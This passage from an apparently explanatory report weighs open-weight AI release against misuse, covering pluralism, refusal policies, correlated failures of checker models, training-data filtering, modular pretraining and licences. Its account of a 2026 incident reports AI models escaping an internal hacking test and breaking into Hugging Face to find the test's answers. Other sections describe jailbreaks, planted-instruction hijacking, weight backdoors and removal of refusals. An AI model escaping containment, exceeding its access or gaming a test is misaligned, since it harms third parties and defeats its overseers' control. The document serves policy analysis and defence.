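Each kind of pluralism has its own difficulties. Presenting every view can give weak ones too much credit, and someone still has to decide which are reasonable. A model steered towards a group's perspective may produce a stereotype of it, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a changed answer doesn't show that the model represents the group faithfully. A general assistant has no obvious population to match. Sorensen and colleagues still think current methods could be moving models in the wrong direction, because their experiments and other studies suggest that standard alignment can reduce distributional pluralism.

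One model can have any of these properties, so they don't by themselves require many models or public weights. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with smaller ones representing particular communities. Open weights make such a system easier to build because someone has to train the community models.

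Sorensen and colleagues mention one problem that a single model can't solve, the unfairness that arises when many institutions make decisions with the same system. If every employer screened applications with one model, an applicant it misjudged could be rejected everywhere. Models with different faults would give that person another chance.

Public weights matter most to groups that a developer won't serve or that don't trust the developer. The developer of a hosted model decides which perspectives users may steer it towards, and can later change that decision. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built a public alternative called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and released its weights, training data and code in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages. For answers on controversial subjects, they used a written charter that draws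 on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus.

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and was well behind the best models even when it came out, so it offers another set of values while adding little to what an attacker could already do. But people who choose it for its values have to accept a weaker assistant. The argument for diverse values supports releasing a frontier model's weights only if groups outside the large companies should also have the best capabilities, and this is where the argument conflicts most with preventing misuse.

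### Changing values and removing limits

Post-training shapes both a model's politics and its refusal to help with a weapon, but the case for letting users change each one is different. Someone who chooses a conservative or socialist assistant mainly affects their own conversations. A limit on dangerous help protects people outside the conversation, who never agreed to the risk. People with opposing views on religion or taxation can also agree that an assistant shouldn't explain how to spread a pathogen.

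Sorensen and colleagues distinguish values from limits. They want users to be able to customise a model "within the bounds of those guardrails", and they accept that developers may rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech. Hartford does not make this distinction in his altered models.

Some requests fall between the two. Advice about abortion is ordinary medical information in one country and may help someone break the law in another. A torture scene in a novel offends some readers but gives nobody a new ability to hurt people. A useful test is how much harm an answer could do to people other than the user, and whether the user could easily cause that harm without it. By this test, most of Hartford's examples concern values. His example of a person curious about how to build a bomb is harder to classify, because the model can't distinguish that person from someone who intends to build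 one.

A developer that hosts a model can let customers change its tone, opinions and subject matter while keeping its refusals on weapons. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can only set these rules in the licence, because training that changes the model's politics can also remove its refusals.

### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 showed how much differences in refusal policy can matter to defenders. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers. The attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The security team wanted to use language models to reconstruct the timeline, find the credentials involved and separate real damage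 from decoys.

The team first sent the material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the material was largely real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was among the models Hugging Face tried first. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the safeguards couldn't distinguish defence from attack, and the closed models were also slower and more expensive.

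Some people drew broad conclusions from the incident. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders needed the same capabilities as attackers and that open models were the fastest way to provide them. Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure. It said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

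The case is good evidence that a strict refusal policy can hurt defenders at a bad moment, and that a second model with a different policy can help. It's much weaker evidence about how often this happens, since it is one incident described mainly by the company involved. It also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis, because the safeguards stopped the closed models before anyone could compare their work with GLM-5.2's.

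GLM-5.2 was useful here because it processed attack code without refusing and could run privately, not because it represented another culture's values. The same lack of refusals would also help an attacker. In the US government evaluators' tests described earlier, GLM-5.2 never refused to help build exploits step by step.

Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it, and thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken hosted model or an open one without restrictions. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test and switched off the filters it normally uses against high-risk cyber activity. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that a research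 model used only inside the company was mainly responsible. The attack didn't depend on published weights, so a ban on publishing them wouldn't have prevented it.

OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' cyber capabilities. A closed developer could therefore have met much of this need by approving the company before the attack. But the programme wouldn't have given Hugging Face a model to run on its own servers, where the stolen credentials would have stayed private.

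### Whether models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, label training data and look for dangerous behaviour. This is more useful when the checking model can detect mistakes that the first one can't. The benefit depends on how differently the models fail, which may have little to do with whether their political opinions differ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Simply counting agreement would be misleading, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, and so match on 82%. An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

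similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models in fact matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and to take into account how much probability each model gives to every option. A score of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict.

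They then had nine open-weight models judge, from their own knowledge, whether 39 models' written answers to difficult academic questions were correct. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflected real ability, since the better models also tended to be more like the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

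For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the same questions came with multiple-choice options, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%. A company that used Qwen2.5-72B to choose between the two would have picked the less accurate model.

Goel and colleagues also found that differences between models helped in training. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes had differed more from the smaller model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the models' difference in accuracy. The larger models seem to have gained some knowledge from the labels that they had lacked.

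These results show only a correlation. To test whether similarity itself biases a judge, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it worse, and Goel and colleagues don't know how to do this. Their measure also relies on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, and two models that make the same mistakes in chemistry won't necessarily both overlook an attempt at sabotage.

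Different safety methods can also fail in the same way. Goel and colleagues cite research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Researchers had proposed unlearning as an additional safeguard, but it changed the model's behaviour in much the same way as refusal training. A developer that combined the two might get less protection than it expected.

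### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' answers are when a request has no single correct answer. They took 100 such requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

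DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining several models may not add real diversity if their developers trained them in similar ways.

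*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a subject and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was still about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

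In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even under settings meant to increase variety. This is about two to three times the share that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, so some of the sameness remains after their correction. They also point out that nobody has compared the models with people, who have described time as a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers for a small comparison but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

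They also asked 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images. Among answers that could be classified, this reduced the share that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Users can therefore get somewhat more varied writing from existing models by changing the prompt, but this doesn't help a developer who needs a checker with different blind spots.

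### Whether open release has increased variety

People can choose from more models than before, but there is little evidence that the models fail in more varied ways. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

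Schaeffer and colleagues' results point in a similar direction. They re-examined metaphors about time from 43 open-weight models in the original study, and 90% of the answers used the river. In their own newer sample of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 81% did. The result for the open-weight models shows that releasing the weights of many models doesn't guarantee many different points of view. The comparison doesn't show that open models are more uniform than closed ones, because the wording of the request differed slightly and some of the newer models listed several metaphors at once.

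One likely cause is that developers use each other's models to write or grade training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and contamination from AI-written text may be responsible, but neither they nor Goel and colleagues established the cause.

No study appears to have compared the variety among models before and after a major release, or estimated what it would have been without open weights. There is better evidence of variety in refusal policies. Hugging Face got help from GLM-5.2 that closed models had refused, and the American evaluators found that Chinese models answered more sensitive biology questions than American ones. Open release may therefore have increased variety in what models refuse more than variety in the mistakes they make. Variety in refusals has mixed effects on safety, while checking models' work depends on variety in mistakes.

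### Why variety helps checking but also misuse

Suppose a company uses three models to check a system's work, and each misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 0.8% of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, 20% get through, the same as with one model.

Suppose that ten models are available to the public and that each has a 5% chance of giving dangerous help with a particular request. If the models always helped with the same requests, the probability that at least one would help is 5%. Independence between the models protects the company, but it also raises an attacker's chance of getting help from at least one of them to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

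Real models lie between these extremes. In the middle row of the table, half of each model's failures happen on cases where every other model fails too, and the rest are independent. All the numbers are invented.

| How the failures are related | Errors that all three checkers miss | Chance that at least one of ten models gives dangerous help |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 40% |
| Half shared | 10% | 25% |
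| Perfectly correlated | 20% | 5% |

The partial overlap removes most of the benefit of checking. All three checkers overlook the same 10% of errors, and adding a fourth or fifth model of the same kind wouldn't help. So the rising similarity that Goel and colleagues measured would matter even if models remained far from identical.

Variety in checking also has a drawback. If the company investigates whenever any of the three checkers raises an alarm, and each independently gives a false alarm on 5% of correct work, it will investigate about 14% of the correct work. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut false alarms to under 1%, but about 10% of errors would then get through.

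An attacker has no such trade-off, because they need only one useful answer and lose little when the other nine models refuse. The limit on misuse therefore depends on the most permissive model that is capable enough to help. Once someone has posted a capable open model with its refusals removed, the chance of getting help approaches 100%, however strict the other models are.

Legitimate users can also choose the most permissive model, as Hugging Face did. Using models to check each other's work, by contrast, only helps if someone combines several models and acts on what they find. This doesn't always require public weights, since a company can send its system's work to another developer's hosted model. Open weights are most useful when the work is confidential or when hosted models would refuse to read it.

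### Badly aligned and censored models

Variety isn't valuable if the additional models are worse. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. When working as an agent, it was also 12 times as likely as the American models to be diverted from the user's task by planted instructions. A model that is less reliable in these ways adds variety without offering values that users might want.

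The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, was much more heavily censored in Chinese than in English. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI, so its choice of which narratives to test isn't neutral. But Chinese models almost certainly censor some subjects, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

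Those rules apply to every developer that offers such a service in China. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so someone who compares their answers about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre may find that they all leave out the same facts. This is a correlated failure in values, and adding more models doesn't correct it. American developers share biases too, as Hartford complained. Having models from both groups to choose from is better than having models from only one, but only for people who notice what is missing and look elsewhere.

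Defenders of open release reply that others can inspect and revise a censored model if they have its weights. In 2025 Naseh and colleagues collected politically sensitive prompts that other models answered but DeepSeek's R1 refused, even when they ran it on their own computers. This showed that the censorship was in the model itself, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Earlier that year the American company Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer such questions. Its staff identified about 300 censored subjects and prepared about 40,000 training prompts in several languages. Perplexity published the weights of the new version, R1 1776, and reported that it answered questions on the censored subjects with almost no loss of reasoning ability.

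This is an advantage over a closed model, which outsiders can question but not correct. Still, people who download the original version keep its censorship, and those who use R1 1776 rely on Perplexity's judgement of what is unbiased. Perplexity also knew roughly which subjects to look for. Refusals are easy to find once someone asks the right question, but an inconvenient fact left out of a fluent answer may go unnoticed even when the model's weights are public.

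## Which forms of release keep the benefits and lower the risk?

A developer has options besides publishing a finished chat model or keeping it on its own servers. It can keep the model from learning the most dangerous material, publish only part of its work, or let outsiders use and study the model before anyone gets the weights. These options prevent only some kinds of misuse, and several give up part of the alignment diversity that makes a release worthwhile.

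### Filtering the training data

Refusal training is easy to undo because the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. Data filtering removes dangerous documents from the training text, so the model never learns what they contain. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject, which is harder than undoing refusal training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training base models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, which they defined using a public set of harmless but related biology papers. A language model listed telltale terms from those papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training text without further checks. A small classifier, which the researchers built, then judged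 whether each remaining document was about a dangerous subject. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main body of training text, they dropped every document the word list had flagged, 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific and instructional text, they compared this strict rule with a milder one that kept any document the classifier had cleared.

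A model can easily beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge without having the knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. So O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

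The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, but the models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Even further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those later defences, though it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

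The protection is modest in absolute terms. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Good training material could be a bigger obstacle. The public biology set and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent would need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting such material would hold an attacker back.

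Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. The filtered models answered questions well when given the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A model might still help by finding and combining many documents. Human experts do this better than novices, and a filtered model may do it worse for lack of background knowledge, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

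Filtering the training data leaves the developer free to post-train the model however it likes, so models can still differ in their alignment methods, values and refusal policies. But legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, get a model that contains less information about their subject. The developer can't recall a filtered model once it is public, and a bad filter is hard to fix because the mistake may only show up at the end of a long training run.

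### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Detailed knowledge of a virus is mostly particular facts, which models learn from a small share of their training documents. If those documents are missing, a model has few ways to work the facts out from the rest of the text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why their filtering worked, while other researchers who filtered out toxic text got much weaker results. A model doesn't need specialised knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

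Hacking skill overlaps much more with ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code closely, notice a missing check, run the program and try again when something fails, as a good coding assistant already does. Most of the skill would therefore remain if developers removed articles about attacks from the training data. Eliminating it would mean removing so much code that the model would no longer be a useful coding assistant. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. Instructions for many known attacks are also public, so a user could give them to the model.

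Filtering doesn't always work for biology either. It made little difference to gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues conclude that removing only a narrow topic within a science doesn't seem to give lasting protection. Developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

Dangerous documents are also hard to label accurately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. In a collection with 10,000 dangerous documents, a filter with those rates would remove 9,800 of them, miss 200, and also remove about 12,500 harmless ones. The 200 it misses might be enough to matter, because larger models learn more from fewer examples.

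### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Shilov and colleagues tried to make the model compensate for such mistakes. They trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small group of its weights for biology. Training on an article labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero.

Knowledge from unlabelled biology text also tended to collect in the reserved weights, because those weights already handled the subject. The method therefore tolerated labelling errors better than filtering did. The altered model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology, about as many as a strictly filtered model. A model whose biology knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training needed only 13 million. The method made the model about 6% less efficient at learning everything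 else.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. In each layer of the network, they added small modules beside the main block, which they call the core:

layer output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + mₖ × moduleₖ(x)

Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always trained the virology module but changed the shared weights only about half the time. One training run could therefore produce models with and without virology, as well as models with other combinations of subjects.

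After removing a module, the researchers measured how well the model still predicted text on that module's subject. The score is how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted that text equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 matches that model 60% of the way through training. The score doesn't fall to zero because general skill with language helps a model predict text on any subject.

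In a model with 800 million weights, removing modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language worked about as well as training separate filtered models and used a fifth of the computing power. When only half the training data was labeled, module removal scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for ordinary filtering. Both methods excluded the subject more completely in larger models, up to 5 billion weights.

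A developer could delete the virology module, publish the rest, and serve the complete model to approved biologists. Roland and colleagues suggest using modular training this way for open releases. In July 2026, Anthropic, which took part in the research, called modular training a promising way to make open weights safer. Publishing the reduced model would be as permanent as any other release, but the developer would keep control of the dangerous part. This approach would preserve the same variety of methods and values as filtering would.

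The evidence is still limited. The researchers don't know whether post-training would blur the separation, and they tested resistance against only about half a million tokens of further training, far less than O'Brien and colleagues used. They measured how well the models predicted text but didn't test what the models could do. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, so removing it doesn't show that a model can lose the ability to write exploits and still program well.

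### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model. One approach simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe under them. Another, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activity and it can't produce a coherent answer.

Researchers who propose such defences often report that they survive training on thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. More durable defences tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* similarly reports that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current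 methods. The durability reported in *Deep Ignorance* warrants some caution too, because the people who built the filter also ran the attacks, though they published the models so others can check.

Circuit breaking may still be useful alongside filtering, because it stopped models from using dangerous information in a document the user supplied, which filtering couldn't do. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. They also tried teaching models false biology, in the hope that an attacker would have to correct it first. This failed, and some models scored higher on the dangerous questions than before.

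At present, training a model to resist retraining mostly delays people who lack skill and wouldn't download a copy that someone else had altered. Better versions could reduce alignment diversity. A model that resisted all retraining would also hinder a religious group that wanted to give it different values or a researcher who wanted to test another alignment method, so the resistance would have to apply only to dangerous abilities.

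### Adding alignment data to pretraining

Developers can also change how a base model's training data portrays AI. This data contains many stories and articles in which AI systems turn against people, and a model may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a policy explainer, describes an experiment in which researchers added many documents about well-behaved AI, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after post-training but didn't disappear. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

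The explainer suggests that alignment learned this early might be harder to remove. That is plausible, but the results it describes don't include an attempt to remove it. The technique also addresses a different danger from misuse. It might make a model less likely to deceive its user, but a criminal wants a model that does what the user asks, and training text about well-behaved AI doesn't keep the model from learning how a virus spreads. The technique would mainly help here by adding variety to alignment methods, since few released models are known to use it.

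### Publishing less

Releasing a smaller model is the simplest way to publish less. Removing a small model's refusals usually exposes less knowledge than removing a larger model's, as FAR.AI's safety-gap tests showed. The small model can still reflect its developer's alignment method, values and refusal policy. It may also share some of the larger model's failures, as Xiao and Aranguri found when they tested two sizes of OLMo 2. But the release is still irreversible, and small models keep improving. GLM-5.3-Flash was good enough to build a working browser exploit for about $20 with an expert's help. A developer therefore has to test the small model rather than assume that its size makes it safe.

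Publishing the training recipe and data without the weights allows less misuse than releasing the weights. A university can follow a recipe to train a model with a few billion weights, but few criminals could afford to reproduce a frontier model. Other developers and governments could, and the recipe might help them build stronger models. Like released weights, a published recipe can't be withdrawn. This option supports variety in alignment methods, because outsiders can repeat the training with one step changed. It does little for people who want a capable assistant with other values, unless somebody pays to train one.

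*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers and standards bodies agree on when to release each component, based on what people could do with different combinations. For example, a preference dataset may be harmless by itself, but together with base weights it supplies much of what someone needs to build an assistant.

A developer could also publish the base weights and keep the chat version private. This is less cautious than it sounds, because a base model has no refusals to remove, and Alpaca showed how cheaply people can turn one into an assistant.

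Alpaca was a weak assistant, though, and post-training has become much more expensive since. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training its V3.2 model took more than a tenth as much computing power as pretraining. Much of that work teaches a model to use tools and persist through long tasks, skills an attacker needs to break into a network. Withholding the chat version might therefore hinder cyberattackers more than it hinders someone who only wants answers about biology. The protection would end once a well-funded group published its own post-trained version, which the developer couldn't prevent.

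With base weights, outsiders can apply any alignment method and train in any values they can afford to. But they can't see the developer's own method and refusal policy, because the chat model is unpublished. If that model is unusual, as a Claude model would be among open ones, releasing only the base weights withholds the alignment that would have added variety.

### Giving access without giving away the weights

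Structured access lets outsiders use, study or fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. Seger and colleagues looked for less risky ways to achieve three aims of open release: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. They proposed access for researchers and auditors, organised collaborations, and a public voice in decisions about how AI is developed, though they accept that these substitutes have shortcomings. Giving the public a voice probably does the least for diversity, because a vote on one model's values still results in a single model.

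Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to what users with unusual values want. A customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses it over the internet. The developer can reject the examples, filter the copy's answers or close the account. FAR.AI's tests showed that screening is imperfect, and Casper and colleagues describe detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. Still, the developer can correct a mistake afterwards, which it couldn't do with published weights. Customers can vary the model's values only within limits the developer sets, and they depend on it to keep the service running.

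The value of access to researchers depends mainly on how much of the model it lets them inspect and change. An ordinary chat interface would not have let Arditi and colleagues find and suppress the internal pattern behind refusal, but a service that let researchers record and change a model's internal activity might have. Such a service could also offer copies of the model from different stages of training. Sending the weights to approved researchers is riskier because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA models did.

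Such a service could preserve most of what researchers gain from variety in alignment methods and failures, while preventing almost all public misuse. The developer's ability to end it at any time is an advantage but also the objection to it, because a company might turn away its critics or retire a model before anyone could repeat an awkward result. Full access for auditors has the narrower purpose of informing the release decision. The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff rated such access one of the two most important measures for managing the risks of open weights, along with curating the training data, though they called their ratings best guesses.

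A developer can also give capable models to vetted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Approved users get a looser refusal policy than the public, which preserves some variety in refusals where it is most useful. The developer can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. But early access doesn't help defenders like Hugging Face who need a model on their own servers.

Engineers have proposed ways to keep the benefits of release while lowering the risk. In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. Users can't run the whole model alone, but the two sides must communicate for every fragment of text, which is slow, and in tests on small models attackers could easily reconstruct the hidden part. Another proposal lets a model run only on special secure hardware. A third keeps the published model encrypted, so that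 it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted for it, but existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of weights. Casper and colleagues consider these last two suitable for niche uses at best.

### Widening access in stages

These forms of access can also be steps towards publication. Thinking Machines proposes that at each step a developer should "choose the most open option the evidence supports" and use the results to decide the next step. A model might begin with monitored access, then become available for hosted fine-tuning or to vetted defenders, and only later have its weights published. If the evidence is unfavourable, the developer can wait until defences improve, as Seger and colleagues also suggested.

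This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who judges it. Thinking Machines applied it to its own models and had a commercial interest in the outcome. *Beyond the Binary* recommends something similar, in which stricter evidence of safety would allow wider release, and calls for involving outside evaluators and standards bodies. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that the weights of some future models might go only to verified users. That would give those users privacy and control, but one leak would make the weights public.

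More fundamentally, the early stages may not show what will happen in the last one, because criminals who expect monitoring can wait for the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a rehearsal would usually want to leave the training data unrestricted to see realistic misuse. This would give better evidence, but with a dangerous model the developer would knowingly allow some of the harm that the rehearsal was meant to prevent.

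Publishing the weights after a delay prevents their misuse only during the delay, so its value depends on what defenders do in that time. In cybersecurity, they can use the hosted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a private copy, and a few months may be enough to fix the most important software. For biology, Anthropic argues that an attacker might move quickly with widely available materials, while building a defence against a new pathogen could take years even in the best case. If so, a six-month delay would achieve little. Once the weights are published, researchers and users get all three kinds of alignment diversity, and the developer cannot undo the release.

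Staged release can also be too slow. Thinking Machines warns that defenders need to work with capable models while those models are still relevant, and a long series of reviews could take longer than a model stays useful.

### What licences can enforce

A licence sets out who may use the weights and for what. Acceptable-use terms may forbid weapons work, fraud or surveillance, and can require anyone who redistributes the model to include the same terms. They work best against companies, which the developer can find and sue. They also give a hosting platform a clear reason to remove an altered copy.

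Licence terms can't stop a user nobody can identify. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. Even if a developer learns of such a case, there may be no court that would enforce the terms. The developer also can't cancel a permissive licence after a model turns out to be dangerous. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, is irrevocable, so new terms could apply only to later versions.

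Better ways to identify a model's origin would help somewhat. Statistical tests can indicate whether two models were trained independently or one descends from the other, and developers can build a hidden marker, or watermark, into the weights. These methods could expose a company that sells a forbidden derivative. They require access to the suspect model or its answers, so they don't help with a copy that runs in secret. A determined user can also get around some of them.

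Licences that let people modify and share the model can preserve every kind of alignment diversity. Strict terms discourage law-abiding users more than criminals, who would ignore them. A hospital's lawyers, for example, may reject a model because of a vague clause.

### What falls to hosts and deployers

Platforms that distribute open models can refuse to carry versions altered for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove all the models that violate their rules because there are so many. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that taking down a file can still slow its spread, especially if the developer offers a safer replacement. Companies that run open models for customers have more control, because they can filter requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can.

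A business that runs an open model on its own machines takes over most of the developer's remaining duties. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance on this that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026. The guidance lists 30 types of risk in five categories, including cybersecurity, data protection and bias. It advises businesses to filter inputs and outputs, restrict who can use the model, limit request rates and have people oversee it. They should also watch for new attacks, because they can update a filter faster than they can retrain a model.

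Under the guidance, businesses should establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. They can do this through signing, which the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) presents as a basis for trust between model producers and users. The developer computes a short code from the model's files and signs it with a secret key. The user recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the files, the check fails. A valid signature proves only that the files are the ones the developer released, so a dangerous or badly aligned model can still pass.

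Tampering with a model's weights can be hard to notice. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which made it reveal a project's passwords when it encountered a particular trigger. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

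These duties protect a deployer's customers and stop people from misusing its product, while leaving the model's values and alignment method up to the deployer. They have no effect on an attacker who runs a private copy of the model, for example to break into networks, because that attacker won't install a filter against their own use.

### The options compared

The last column of the table shows whether the developer can still take the step back after outsiders have received what it offers.

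| Option | Misuse it prevents | Alignment diversity it preserves | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Some help with biological weapons; little hacking | Methods, values and refusal policies | No |
| Removable modules, deleted before release | About the same as filtering, in small tests | Methods, values and refusal policies | No, but the developer keeps the deleted part |
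| Training to resist alteration | Mostly casual misuse | All three kinds, unless it also blocks harmless changes | No |
| Alignment data in pretraining | No deliberate misuse, as far as anyone has shown | Adds a method | No |
| Smaller model | Misuse that needs a stronger model | Methods, values and refusal policies; some failures | No |
| Recipe and data only | Most misuse by people who can't afford the training | Methods | No |
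| Base weights only | Some misuse of agents, until someone else posts an assistant | Others can add methods and values; the developer's own are missing | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Most, if screening works | Values, within the developer's limits | Yes |
| Researcher access on the developer's servers | Nearly all | Methods and failures, for approved researchers | Yes |
| Vetted defenders first | Most | Refusal policies, for approved users | Yes |
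| Weights after a delay | Private misuse during the delay only | All three kinds, but later | Only before publication |
| Licence terms | Misuse by companies that can be identified and sued | All three kinds, if the terms allow changes | Usually only for later versions |
| Controls by hosts and deployers | Misuse of their own services | All three kinds, as far as they allow | Yes, by the host or deployer |

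## How have developers weighed the two considerations?

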